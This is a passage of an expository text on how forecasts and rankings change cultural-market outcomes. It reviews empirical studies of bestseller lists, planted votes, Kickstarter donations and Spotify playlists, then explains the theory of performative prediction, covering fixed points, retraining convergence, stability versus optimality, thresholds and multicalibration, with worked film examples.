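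### Books left off the bestseller list

The *New York Times* bestseller list is based on a weekly survey of nearly 4,000 bookshops and some wholesalers, so it sometimes misses a book that sold enough to qualify. Sorensen (2006), in *Bestseller Lists and Product Variety*, checked the list against BookScan's sales figures for 2001 and 2002. He found 182 occasions, most of them narrow misses, on which a hardcover novel outsold the book in 15th and last place but did not appear.

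He then compared 44 books that entered the list in places 13 to 15 with 75 that should have entered there but were omitted. Sales of nearly all novels fall from week to week, and over the next week they fell by 7.6% for the listed books and 22.7% for the omitted ones. Being on the list therefore seems to have added about 19% to sales in the first week. The estimate is imprecise and not statistically significant by the usual standard, even on a one-sided test (p = 0.08). It also assumes that the omissions were random. The two groups were similar in price and subject, but the survey might more easily miss a book that sold in a burst at a few shops, and sales of such a book might also be more likely to drop sharply the next week.

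For a second method, Sorensen used all the weekly data, which covered more than 1,200 novels. He modelled a book's sales in any week as a fraction λ of its sales the week before, with a different λ for each book, and tested whether λ rose when the book was on the list. Since the printed list reflected sales from three weeks earlier, a rise was unlikely to be just a result of the sales that had put the book there. In a book's first week on the list, λ rose by 0.087 on average. It rose by 0.35 for the 11 debut authors who made the list and hardly at all for established authors. Buyers already expect a new John Grisham novel to be a bestseller, so they learn nothing from seeing it on the list.

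Sorensen's draft translates the figure for debut authors into 57% more sales over a year, which is too high. Suppose a novel sells 1,000 copies in its first week, λ is 0.7, and the book makes the list in week four. Without the listing, it would sell about 3,330 copies in the year. In the model, the listing adds about 570 copies, which is 57% of the first week's sales but only 17% of the year's. The same correction reduces the gain for an average listed book from 13.7% to about 4%. Sorensen's 2007 article keeps the general conclusion that the effect is modest for most books and much larger for debuts.

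Shops discount bestsellers and put them on a special rack, so the list might raise sales through promotion alone. Sorensen thought this unlikely because promotion continues while a book is on the list and stops abruptly when it leaves, yet he found no clear effect after the first week and little change when a book dropped off. He concluded that the list gives buyers new information. This is reasonable, but the information could be that a book is popular or simply that it exists, and a reader who has never heard of a first novel can learn both from the list. Sorensen's results therefore separate the effect of information from that of shop promotion better than they separate the effect of learning that a book is popular from that of learning that it exists.

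When Oprah Winfrey or the programme *Good Morning America* picked a book for a television book club, its sales rose far more than when a book appeared on the *New York Times* list. A television book club reaches millions of viewers who trust its host, and it gives them a reason to read the same book at the same time. A forecast from a source like that could well have a larger effect than one from a trade magazine.

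### Planted votes

On social news sites, users vote on one another's posts and comments. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) gave randomly chosen comments on one such site a false up-vote or down-vote. A false up-vote made positive ratings 32% more likely and raised the final rating by 25% on average. Users corrected the false down-votes.

This experiment comes close to isolating the effect of belief, because the site ordered comments by time and an extra vote could not move a comment up the page. It is also evidence against the idea, which Krumme and colleagues drew from Music Lab, that popularity influences only what people try. Here it seems to have influenced how users judged comments they could already see, although an up-vote may also have changed which users voted. For anyone interested in markets, the main weakness is that voting is free, and people may follow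 the crowd more readily when clicking than when buying a hardcover.

Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, ran a similar test on Reddit, where votes do change the order of posts and comments. Between September 2013 and January 2014, their program randomly gave each of 93,019 posts and 96,486 comments an up-vote, a down-vote or no vote. It recorded each score four days later, and they subtracted the planted vote.

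| Planted vote | Final score of posts | Final score of comments |
|---|---|---|
| Up-vote | 11.0% higher | No significant change in the average |
| Down-vote | 5.2% lower | 37.4% lower |

On Reddit, users did not correct the down-votes, most likely because a down-vote there pushes a comment down the page and the site shows only the top 200 comments by default, so users may not have seen the comments they could have corrected. But the two experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the site that Muchnik and colleagues used had friendships between users, and they planted each vote as soon as a comment appeared, whereas Glenski and Weninger waited up to an hour. The Reddit averages also depend heavily on a few posts with enormous scores, so the direction of the effects is more reliable than the exact percentages.

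If this reading is right, a mistaken forecast of failure does less damage when the work remains available. Audiences can still see a badly reviewed film and contradict the review, but they lose that chance once a cinema chain drops the film.

### Random donations on Kickstarter

The field experiment closest to a forecast that attracts investment took place on Kickstarter, a website where people raise money from the public for projects such as games, films and albums. Van de Rijt and three co-authors published it in 2014 together with experiments on three other sites. *Success breeds success up to a point* (Healy, 2014) quotes the main results. The researchers took 200 new projects that had no backers and donated a small percentage of the funding goal to 100 of them, chosen at random. Of the projects that received a donation, 70% later attracted at least one other backer, compared with 39%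 of those that received nothing. The projects that received a donation averaged 2.49 later donations, not counting the researchers' own, compared with 1.11 for the rest.

The small donation had a large effect, and random assignment rules out the explanation that the researchers had picked better projects. The donation showed that one person thought the project worth paying for and brought the goal slightly closer. It may also have made the project easier to find, if the site's sorting favoured projects with backers. The experiment cannot separate these effects, but the reduction in the amount still needed was probably too small to matter much. The increase therefore probably came from people's belief in the project, its visibility, or both.

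What people expect others to do matters especially on Kickstarter, which collects the money only if a project reaches its goal. Someone who expects a project to fall short has little reason to pledge. A credible forecast of success could give people a reason, and their pledges would help make the forecast correct. Still, one anonymous donation may persuade people more than a stranger's free prediction would, because the donor has paid money.

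In a further experiment, the researchers varied the amount of early support for projects with goals of up to $5,000. Some projects received nothing, some received 1% of the goal from one donor, and some received 4% from four donors. Later backers gave to 32% of the projects with no early donor, 74% of those with one and 87% of those with four. The difference between one donor and four was not statistically significant, and van de Rijt and his co-authors concluded that additional early support brings diminishing returns. They took this as a reason to think that cumulative advantage alone may not produce extreme inequality.

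The figures support that conclusion less well than they seem to. The share of projects with at least one later backer cannot exceed 100%, so it has little room to rise once it has reached 74%. The share with no later backers fell from 68% to 26% with one donor, then halved to 13% with four. The first donor made the most difference, but the next three may have mattered too. A project that attracts one later backer, or even two or three, may also still not get its money. The experiment is strong evidence that early support attracts further support, but much weaker evidence about which projects end up being made.

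An experiment on petitions gives a far smaller estimate. In an earlier study, in 2014, van de Rijt and his co-authors added 12 signatures to each of 100 petitions on Change.org. Those petitions gained 2.32 further signatures on average, compared with 1.74 for 100 others, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.079). Van de Rijt and colleagues therefore wrote 400 petitions of their own, all calling for US states to tax the rich more heavily, and started them with 5, 23, 41 or 59 signatures. The signatures came from 60 students and staff at Stony Brook University who agreed with the petitions. Even 59 signatures were too few to put a petition on the site's homepage or its list of popular petitions, so the number could affect what people believed about a petition but not how visible it was.

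Petitions that started with 5 signatures later gained an average of 0.47 signatures, and those that started with 59 gained 0.81. These averages exclude people who signed more than one of the petitions, including one who signed 321. The increase was 72%, but from a very low base, with about 150 planted signatures producing one extra. The researchers judged that an effect of this size could not decide whether a petition succeeds.

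The petition results are too weak to show that belief does little or that the Kickstarter result must come from visibility. A petition needed five signatures to appear on the list of recent petitions, so none of the 400 started from zero, and the Kickstarter effect was greatest in the step from zero to one. People can also learn little from a stranger's signature about whether a tax is a good idea, but they can learn something from a stranger's money about whether a board game is worth having.

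Support does not always attract more support. Greenbaum (2019), in *Olin research*, describes research by Dennis Zhang and others suggesting that Kickstarter backers find a project more appealing before it reaches its goal than afterwards. Zhang's explanation is that people like to help. *Social information decreases giving in late-stage fundraising campaigns* reports a related pattern on a charity website, where campaigns close to their goal received larger gifts on average if they had few donors than if they had many. A forecast that a campaign is certain to succeed could therefore put off people who want their money to make a difference, and so be partly self-defeating. However, *Follow the crowd*, a field experiment with 24,070 participants, found that information about what others had given raised the average donation on a crowdfunding site by 17%.

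People who buy shares in a young company have less reason to be generous. Åstebro, Fernández and colleagues (2024), in *Herding in equity crowdfunding*, modelled informed and uninformed investors who arrive one after another and see what earlier investors have done. Data from a large European platform fitted the model, which suggests that the investors were learning sensibly from each other rather than copying blindly. Even sensible investors can go wrong, because if the first few happen to hold back, later ones may take the lack of money as bad news and hold back too. Where a company gets nothing unless it reaches its target, the fundraising then fails, and nobody finds out whether the early doubts were justified. These data are weaker evidence of cause and effect than the Kickstarter experiment, because nobody assigned early investments at random.

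### What a place on a playlist adds

Spotify, the largest music streaming service, promotes songs mainly through playlists that users can follow. Its editors compile most of the widely followed playlists, and they pick songs they expect people to like. Simply comparing songs on and off a playlist would therefore exaggerate the playlist's effect. In *Platforms, Power, and Promotion*, Aguiar and Waldfogel (2020) used four methods to avoid this problem, with data from 2017. The table shows three of them.

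| Playlist | How Spotify chose the songs | What the researchers compared | Estimated gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's Top Hits (18.5 million followers) | Editors, mostly from songs already doing well | The same song just before and after it joined or left | 19.4 million streams |
| Global Top 50 (11.5 million followers) | Automatically, from recent streams | Songs that just made the list and songs that just missed it | About 3 million streams |
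| New Music Friday, first place in the US | Editors, usually on the day of release | The same song in countries that ranked it differently | About 14 million streams |

The gain from Today's Top Hits was almost a quarter of the average total for songs on that playlist, worth about $77,000 in royalties from Spotify. The estimate depends on some strong assumptions. Songs were already gaining listeners when they joined, and other playlists sometimes added them at about the same time. The daily figures also cover only songs in a country's top 200, and the researchers multiplied an effect measured over a few days by an average stay of 74 days. But the sudden jump when a song joins and the sudden fall when it leaves are hard to explain without the playlist.

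Most of this effect probably comes from visibility. A follower who presses play hears the next song without choosing it, and may never learn how popular it is. The Global Top 50 is also a chart, so it shows listeners what the rest of the world is playing. Just making that list raised a song's streams by about 4.7%, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of listeners learning that the song was popular from the effect of the playlist playing it to them. The estimate also applies only to songs at the bottom of the list.

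New Music Friday is more useful for studying forecasts, because its editors rank songs before there is any streaming data. Close to 85% of the songs they placed first in a country later reached its top 200, compared with about 10% of those they placed 20th. Songs in first place were more than 80 percentage points more likely to reach the chart than songs in 50th place. When Aguiar and Waldfogel compared the same song across the 26 countries in their data, this gap shrank to just under 50 points, so roughly 60% of the editors' apparent skill was the effect of the ranking itself.

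That share would be too high if editors put a song first in the countries where they knew people would like it. The researchers tested this by comparing only countries with similar tastes, such as the United States, Canada and Britain, and by leaving out domestic music. The results hardly changed. Their fourth method relied on differences in market size, because in countries with a lot of home-grown music, foreign songs get pushed down the list for reasons unrelated to their appeal. This method gave a slightly smaller effect, with much more uncertainty. The ranking clearly mattered, but it remains uncertain exactly how much was due to the editors' skill and how much to their influence.

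*Platform Power Struggle* (Aguiar, Waldfogel and Zeijen, 2024) extended the analysis to the 3,267 most-followed playlists for new music. Each additional 1,000 followers brought a song 6.6 more streams a day. Together these playlists accounted for 16% of streams in the top 200 at the start of 2020, up from 12% in 2017. Their influence was therefore considerable, but most listening to hit songs had some other cause.

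Spotify may have reasons to promote a song besides its expected success, since music from independent labels is widely thought to cost the company less than music from the three major labels. Aguiar and colleagues found that, compared with playlists run by the major labels, Spotify's own playlists promoted new independent songs more heavily than their later success justified. The major labels have an interest in promoting their own music, so the comparison does not show which side was biased. If a company's rankings can themselves make songs succeed, their accuracy is poor evidence that the company ranked the songs honestly.

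### How long an advantage lasts

Playlists can raise a song's streams, but how long the gain lasts depends on the playlist. When Today's Top Hits added Kane Brown's "What Ifs" in October 2017, the song's daily streams in the United States rose by roughly 100,000. They fell by about the same amount when it left the playlist four weeks later. Across all the songs that Aguiar and Waldfogel studied, the drop in daily streams when a song left Today's Top Hits was about four-fifths of the gain when it joined. New Music Friday had a more lasting effect. Songs stay on it for only a week, but a high position still made a song more likely to be in the top 200 after 100 days, and songs by completely new artists benefited about as much as others.

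The difference makes sense if the effect lasts when people discover something new. Most followers of Today's Top Hits already know the songs, so the playlist mainly affects what they hear that day. A song on New Music Friday is new to everyone, and listeners who like it can return to it or tell their friends. Sorensen's debut novelists fit the same pattern. His model assumes that a gain in one week carries over into the next, and the data give this some support. If the extra sales had been a one-week spike, λ should have fallen below its normal level afterwards, but he found no clear sign of that. However, he pooled all the later weeks on the list, so he could have missed a brief drop.

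In the results that Healy reports, the 2014 experiments lasted between two weeks and a few months at most, and the advantage never disappeared. On Epinions, a site that paid people for reviews that users found helpful, one early "very helpful" rating led to 14.9 later positive ratings after two weeks, compared with 11.4 without it. On Wikipedia, editors who received an unexpected award still had more awards from colleagues a month later. But these are running totals, which rarely go down. If a planted donation brings a project two extra backers on the first day and then influences no one else, the project is still two ahead at the end. The gap would have to keep widening to be evidence of cumulative advantage.

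None of these experiments can show whether the market eventually put the best works on top. Music Lab measured each song's appeal from the choices of a separate group of listeners, but nobody has such a group for Kickstarter projects or new novels. Random assignment shows that the randomly chosen projects did better than they would have otherwise, but not which of them deserved to. There is also little time for a correction. About 74% of the novels in Sorensen's data had their best sales week within a month of publication, while the printed list ran three weeks behind the sales it ranked.

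## The theory of forecasts that change their own target

Researchers have estimated how much a donation planted on Kickstarter or a high place on a playlist changed later outcomes. A forecaster in such a market has to predict what will happen after people react to the prediction. Long before machine-learning researchers took up the question, economists argued over whether anyone could do this.

### Can a public forecast be correct?

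In his 1928 thesis, Oskar Morgenstern, later one of the founders of game theory, argued that a forecast published with enough authority would change the economic activity it described and so invalidate itself. A forecaster might try to allow for the reaction, but people would then react to the adjusted forecast, which would need another adjustment, and so on without end.

In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, found a way out of this regress. They asked whether any forecast equals the outcome it causes. If publishing the forecast P leads to the outcome R(P), the forecast is correct when R(P) = P. Mathematicians call such a value of P a fixed point.

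Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, explain the argument with a graph. The forecast runs from 0 to 1 along the bottom of a square, and the outcome runs from 0 to 1 up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. A curve shows the outcome for every possible forecast. It starts on the left edge, on or above the diagonal, and ends on the right edge, on or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and at that point the forecast comes true.

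Suppose a film's chance of success is 0.1 + 0.6p when the published forecast is p. The film has a 10% chance if the forecast is 0% and a 70% chance if the forecast is 100%, perhaps because the studio has booked more cinemas. On the graph this is a straight line that starts at 0.1, ends at 0.7 and crosses the diagonal at 0.25. A forecast of 25% is correct, because it gives the film a chance of 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.25.

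The proof works only if the curve has no jumps. Suppose a studio reshoots a film only if the forecast is below 0.5, and the chance of success is 0.6 with reshoots and 0.2 without. Any forecast below 0.5 makes the chance 0.6, and any other forecast makes it 0.2, so no forecast is correct. The curve jumps over the diagonal without meeting it. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, describe the same problem for a forecast of Covid-19 cases that triggers social distancing, and note that it is sometimes called the prophet's dilemma. One way to avoid it is to forecast the result of each possible decision separately.

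Repeatedly adjusting a forecast may never make it correct, even when a correct forecast exists. If a forecast of p gave a film a 1 − p chance of success, a forecast of 0.5 would be correct. But a forecaster who started at 0.9 would see 10% of films succeed, switch to 0.1, see 90% succeed and switch back. In *Reflexive Prediction* (1965), Grunberg and Modigliani corrected a philosopher who thought their theorem was about adjustments that gradually catch up with people's reactions. They had proved only that a correct forecast exists, and a forecaster who knew how people would react could publish it straight away.

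Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, objects that the forecaster must know the whole function R, including how much people will believe the forecast, and that the correct forecast changes with the level of belief. If people trusted the film forecast only half as much, so that the chance of success was 0.1 + 0.3p, the correct forecast would be about 0.14 instead of 0.25. Grunberg and Modigliani seem too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social forecasting were "those of private predictions", meaning predictions that nobody else hears. A company can forecast sales well in private and still have little idea how a public forecast would change them.

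In Palacio-Vera's model, the difficulty of making a correct public forecast depends on the audience. Some people are "trackers", who do what they expect others to do, and some are "hermits", who do the opposite. If nearly everyone is a tracker and believes the forecast, it can come true even if the forecaster could not have predicted the outcome correctly in private, so the main obstacle is credibility. If there are many hermits, the forecaster must first be able to predict the outcome privately. The audiences in Music Lab were mostly trackers, while donors who lose interest in a campaign that looks certain to succeed behave more like hermits.

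Assuming a smooth curve is also more restrictive than it looks when people learn more from a forecast than the number itself. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) continued Grunberg and Modigliani's work with a model of trade under uncertainty. In that model, a statistically correct public prediction could fail to exist, even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it used only a very narrow class of data.

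### How retraining can settle on a forecast

A company that does not know how people will react to its forecasts usually retrains its software. It uses a forecasting rule for a while, fits a new rule to the results and repeats. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when this process settles on a stable rule. They took the word "performative" from a tradition that began in the philosophy of language. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that saying "I promise" makes a promise rather than describing one.

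Let θ be the numbers that define a forecasting rule. In the film example, all the films are alike, so θ is a single number, the forecast p. A case z consists of a film's features, such as its cast and budget, and its outcome. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of cases that results once people act on the rule's forecasts. For the identical films, D(p) is success with probability 0.1 + 0.6p and failure otherwise.

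A loss function ℓ(z; θ) measures the error of the rule on each case. With squared error, the loss is (y − p)², where y is 1 if the film succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is q, the expected squared error is

q(1 − q) + (q − p)²

The term q(1 − q) reflects the uncertainty that remains even for someone who knows q. It is largest when q is 1/2 and zero when the outcome is certain. The other term is the penalty for forecasting something other than q.

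Perdomo and colleagues define the performative risk of a rule as its average loss on the data that it brings about:

PR(θ) = E ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

where E denotes the average. A rule is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of all. It is performatively stable if no rival rule has a lower loss on the data from D(θ), so that retraining would return the same rule. The difference is that the test for stability judges every rival on the current rule's data, whereas the test for optimality judges each rival on the data that it would itself produce.

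Now suppose a company starts by giving every film a 90% chance of success. The actual chance is then 0.1 + 0.54 = 0.64, so 64% of its films succeed. The forecast with the lowest squared error on those results is 0.64, which becomes the next forecast.

| Forecast in use | Share of films that succeed | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.900 | 0.640 | 0.298 |
| 0.640 | 0.484 | 0.274 |
| 0.484 | 0.390 | 0.247 |
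| 0.390 | 0.334 | 0.226 |
| 0.250 (where retraining settles) | 0.250 | 0.1875 |
| 0 (never reached by retraining) | 0.100 | 0.100 |

The distance from 0.25 shrinks by 40% each round, from 0.65 to 0.39 to 0.234 and so on. The company's own falling forecasts are causing fewer films to succeed every year, though the company may think that its forecasts are only following a declining market.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining always converges to a single stable rule if

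ε < γ/β

The sensitivity of the distribution map, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the rule. The earth mover's distance measures this shift by how much probability must move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Raising the film forecast by 0.1 moves 0.06 of probability from failure to success, so ε is 0.6. γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its lowest point, and β is a limit on how quickly the slope of the loss changes when the data or the rule changes.

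The condition follows from a chain of three effects. Changing the rule shifts the data by at most ε times as much. That shift changes the slope of the loss curve by at most β times the shift. The change in slope then moves the curve's lowest point, which becomes the new rule, by at most 1/γ times that change. Each retraining therefore multiplies the distance to the stable rule by at most εβ/γ, and the distance shrinks towards zero if this factor is below 1. For squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The film example satisfies it, with a factor of exactly 0.6.

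If ε is γ/β or more, retraining may or may not converge. The film whose chance of success is 1 − p has an ε of exactly 1, and its forecasts jump between 0.9 and 0.1 for ever. Perdomo and colleagues also found that convergence is guaranteed only if the loss is curved. With a linear loss, retraining can swing from one extreme to the other even if forecasts barely affect the data, because nothing keeps the best rule near the middle. In ordinary machine learning, weaker curvature usually just slows training.

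### When the most accurate forecast is wrong

Retraining settles at 0.25, where the forecast is correct and the expected squared error is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. A forecast of 0 is wrong, since the film then succeeds 10% of the time, but its expected squared error is only 0.10. In the formula, the forecast's inaccuracy adds 0.1² = 0.01, while the remaining uncertainty falls from 0.1875 to 0.09 because the forecast makes failure more likely and the outcome easier to predict.

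For any forecast p, the performative risk in this market is 0.1 + 0.4p − 0.2p². This risk rises from p = 0 to p = 1, so the performatively optimal forecast is 0, whereas the only stable forecast is 0.25. The two differ because the outcome is partly a matter of chance. In Grunberg and Modigliani's model, the forecast completely determines the outcome, so every correct forecast has zero error and none is more accurate than another.

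No amount of data collected under the stable forecast would reveal the better score. While the company forecasts 0.25, a quarter of its films succeed. An analyst who tested a forecast of 0 on those results would calculate an error of 0.25, worse than 0.1875, and reject it. The error would fall to 0.10 only after the company had adopted the forecast and studios had reacted. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide performative risk into learning, which is how well a rule does on existing data, and steering, which is what it gains by changing the data. For the forecast of 0, learning contributes an error of 0.25 and steering reduces it by 0.15.

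In a milder example, the most accurate rule gives exaggerated forecasts. The numbers come from a biased-coin example by Perdomo and colleagues, applied here to films with and without a star. If forecasts had no effect, a film with a star would succeed with probability 0.6 and one without with probability 0.4. A rule forecasts 0.5 + θ for films with a star and 0.5 − θ for the others, which moves each group's chance by 0.25θ in the direction of the forecast. The stable rule forecasts 0.63 and 0.37, which match the films' resulting chances. The optimal rule forecasts 0.70 and 0.30, although the resulting chances are 0.65 and 0.35. Exaggerating makes outcomes easier to predict by moving both chances further from 0.5, but it reduces the squared error only from 0.232 to 0.230.

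How much the distinction matters therefore depends on the strength of the effect. Perdomo and colleagues proved that the distance between a stable rule and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of change in the data. For identical films and squared error, L is 1 and γ is 2, so the limit is ε. If ε is 0.05, the stable and optimal forecasts can differ by at most five percentage points. If ε is 0.6, the limit is 60 points, which guarantees little on a scale from 0 to 100.

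### Two forecasts that both come true

Studios and publishers often act on a forecast only if it passes a threshold, as Crown did when it decided which books would get a full campaign. Suppose a studio fully markets a film if the forecast chance of success is at least 0.5, and the actual chance is 0.6 with full marketing and 0.2 without it.

If the forecast is 0.6, the studio markets the film fully and the chance of success is 0.6. If the forecast is 0.2, the studio holds back and the chance is 0.2. Both forecasts are correct, and both are performatively stable. Retraining settles on one of them after a single round, depending on the starting forecast. Starting at 0.55 leads to 0.6, and starting at 0.45 leads to 0.2. Two companies with the same software and films could therefore disagree permanently about the films' prospects, even though each company's records showed that its own forecasts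 were right.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data at a stable point never contradict the rule. A studio that uses the forecast of 0.2 learns a lot about films with little marketing but nothing about what full marketing would do. It could find out by fully marketing a few randomly chosen films despite their forecasts, but it would risk money on films it expects to fail.

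Accuracy is a poor way to choose between the two forecasts. The expected squared error is 0.24 for the forecast of 0.6 and 0.16 for the forecast of 0.2, so the lower forecast is performatively optimal. Yet if a success is worth $50 million to the studio and full marketing costs $10 million more, full marketing adds 0.4 × $50 million = $20 million in expected value and leaves the studio $10 million better off per film. The studio needs to know how much full marketing raises the chance of success, and it cannot learn this from either forecast, even though both are correct.

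The convergence theorem does not apply to this studio. Moving the forecast from 0.49 to 0.51 raises the chance of success by 0.4, 20 times the change in the forecast. This ratio grows without limit as the two forecasts get closer together on either side of the threshold, so no finite ε is high enough. A gradual but steep response is also a problem, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) lists it among the cases that the earlier theory leaves out.

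To see why, suppose the chance of success is 0.2 for forecasts up to 0.45, climbs steadily to 0.6 at a forecast of 0.55, and stays there. The curve now has no jumps and meets the diagonal a third time, at about 0.533. That forecast is also correct and performatively stable. But a company that starts at 0.53 will forecast 0.52 next, then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.2, while one that starts at 0.54 will move up to 0.56 and then 0.6. In this literature, "stable" means only that retraining would not move a rule that was already exactly at that point, not that it would bring the rule back after a small disturbance.

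### Calibrated forecasts that explain nothing

Thresholds are so common that a theory without them would be of limited use. In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) gives the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a fixed level. Perdomo proves that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts, however abruptly people react to them, using roughly as much data and computing power as ordinary prediction requires. The forecaster does not need to know how people react, but must choose forecasts partly at random.

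Forecasts are calibrated in this sense if they pass a list of tests chosen in advance. Each test gives every film a weight between −1 and 1, which may depend on the film's features and its forecast. The forecasts pass if the gaps between outcomes and forecasts, multiplied by these weights, average nearly zero. A test might cover only horror films, or mainly films with forecasts near 0.7. Passing such tests for many groups at once is called multicalibration. It is stricter than ordinary calibration, under which forecasts that are too high for horror films can cancel out forecasts that are too low for comedies.

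One algorithm that achieves this is K29, which Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast, it adds up its past errors, giving more weight to those from similar films and similar forecasts. The sum is positive where past forecasts were mostly too low and negative where they were mostly too high. The algorithm then picks the forecast at which the sum is zero. If there is no such forecast, it picks 1 when the sum is always positive and 0 when it is always negative. Whatever happens next, the new error cannot reinforce the accumulated ones, so the total grows slowly compared with the number of forecasts.

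This works even against an opponent who sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. A studio or audience that reacts to forecasts is no harder to handle than that opponent, so Perdomo could apply the guarantee to any reaction. The forecaster turns the sequence into a finished forecasting rule by picking one of the rules used along the way at random for each new film.

Randomizing the forecasts solves the problem of the studio that reshoots films with forecasts below 0.5. Suppose the forecaster randomly picks three-quarters of the films to receive a forecast of 0.4999 and gives the rest 0.5. The studio reshoots the larger group, and 60% of those films succeed, compared with 20% of the films it leaves alone. Overall, half the films succeed, so the forecasts are perfectly calibrated when rounded to two decimal places. Yet the forecaster has said practically the same thing about every film,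 and a film's chance of success depends entirely on which side of the threshold its forecast fell. The forecasts pass because the tests in Perdomo's guarantee must treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike.

Perdomo then proved that multicalibrated forecasts are also performatively stable under squared error when the outcome is either success or failure. This is because the outcomes look as if they were drawn at random using the forecast probabilities, and if those were the true probabilities, no rival forecast could have a lower expected squared error on the same data. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues had similarly shown in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) that a forecast is performatively stable exactly when it is a fixed point. Their result holds for any error measure that always gives the true probability the best expected score when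 forecasts cannot affect outcomes.

Such forecasts can still be about as inaccurate as possible. In Perdomo's counterexample, the chance of success is p + 0.01 if the forecast p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. No single forecast is correct, because the chance of success always differs from the forecast by 0.01. But a forecaster can choose 0.5 or a number very slightly above it with equal probability. The differences then cancel out, and half the films succeed, as forecast.

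The expected squared error is about 0.25, which is practically the worst that any fixed forecast achieves in this market. The forecasts are always about a half, so they explain none of the variation in outcomes. If the forecaster always said 0, only 1% of films would succeed, and if the forecaster always said 1, 99% would. The error would be 0.01 in either case, so the calibrated forecasts have 25 times the error of the best ones. Someone who separated the films forecast at exactly 0.5 from those just above it could in principle notice that 51% of one group and 49% of the other succeed, but they would need about 10,000 films in each group to be reasonably confident that each rate differed from its forecast.

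This market is extreme because a film's chance of success follows the forecast almost perfectly, whatever the film is like. The counterexample proves that calibration does not guarantee accuracy, but not that calibrated forecasts are often this bad. Feedback is weaker in the film example, where a forecast of p leads to a 0.1 + 0.6p chance of success, and the calibrated forecast has less than twice the error of the optimal one.

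Perdomo's theorem covers only forecasts that change outcomes but not the films' features. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, removed this restriction. They used no-regret algorithms, which keep updating a rule so that its average loss ends up nearly as low as that of the best single rule in hindsight. If a forecaster runs such an algorithm and then chooses at random among all the rules it used, the resulting mixture is close to performatively stable for any distribution map. This extends the 2020 result, but a stable mixture may still be far from optimal.

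### What the theory assumes about markets

In the basic framework, as Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, the market responds to every rule as if it were the first one anyone had used. A real studio whose predicted hits failed last year pays less attention to this year's forecasts, and audiences tire of a type of film that forecasts have favoured for a decade. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner list extensions in which the data change gradually or inaccurate predictions reduce trust. Retraining still converges in some of these extensions, under further assumptions about how strongly the market reacts.

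The bigger gap is that nobody knows the distribution map of a real cultural market. Perdomo and colleagues tested their theory on real credit records, but they had to invent how borrowers reacted to the bank's scores. According to Kehrenberg and colleagues, a company that knew the reaction well enough to simulate it could retrain its software in the simulation without affecting anyone. Otherwise it has to estimate the reaction from samples, which introduces errors. It can check whether a rule is stable using only the data that rule produces. Finding an optimal rule is harder, because the company must compare every possible rule, each on the data it would produce.

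Estimates for Spotify's New Music Friday playlist give a rough idea of how strongly outcomes can react to a forecast. Aguiar and Waldfogel attributed roughly 60% of the gap in success between the top and bottom of the list to the ranking itself. If we treat the ranking as a forecast of each song's chances, the outcome moved by about 0.6 for every unit of the forecast, much as in the film example. The comparison is loose because Spotify's ranking also puts the song in front of listeners, which a published number does not. Still, it suggests that an ε of 0.6 is not absurd for a company that both makes the forecast and controls the promotion.

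Studios also release too few films for some of these results to be of practical use. A studio that releases 20 films a year with a true success rate of 25% will measure that rate with a standard error of about ten percentage points. After four rounds of retraining from 0.9, the forecast is only eight points from the value where it settles, so random variation would hide any further progress. To keep the error on ten tests below 0.05 with 95% confidence, Perdomo's calibration guarantee requires about 61,000 films, more than 600 times as many as the major American studios released in 2025. This is a worst-case figure, so fewer might be enough in practice, but the guarantee is much more relevant to songs, which streaming services add by the million.

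Markets also change for reasons unrelated to forecasts. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes that a model causes from external ones, such as the ageing of a hospital's patients. For a film studio, the growth of streaming would be an external change. In the table above, success rates fell because the forecasts fell, but a studio that saw only those rates could easily blame streaming. Other companies' forecasts also matter, because a film's takings depend on what competitors release on the same weekend. Some of the extensions that Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe cover several forecasters, and these need extra conditions to guarantee that simultaneous retraining converges.

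Finally, someone has to decide what the forecasts are for, because the definitions of stability and optimality work with any loss function, including one that ignores accuracy and rewards success. With that loss, the optimal forecast for the identical films is 1, which gives each film a 70% chance of success, the highest possible. In the theory, a company could publish this forecast forever, overstating every film's chances by 30 percentage points, because in a market without memory past errors don't weaken the effect of new forecasts.

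## Predicting bestsellers and hits, and what accuracy figures show

The film examples in the theory assumed a known chance of success, but nobody knows that chance for a real film or novel, so researchers test forecasting software on works whose success or failure is already known. Some programs analyse the text or sound, and others use facts available before release, such as the author's earlier sales. Reported accuracy ranges from no better than guessing to 97%. These percentages measure very different things, and a high figure may reflect an easy test, a mistake in the analysis, or the help a work received from people who already expected it to succeed.

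### Books

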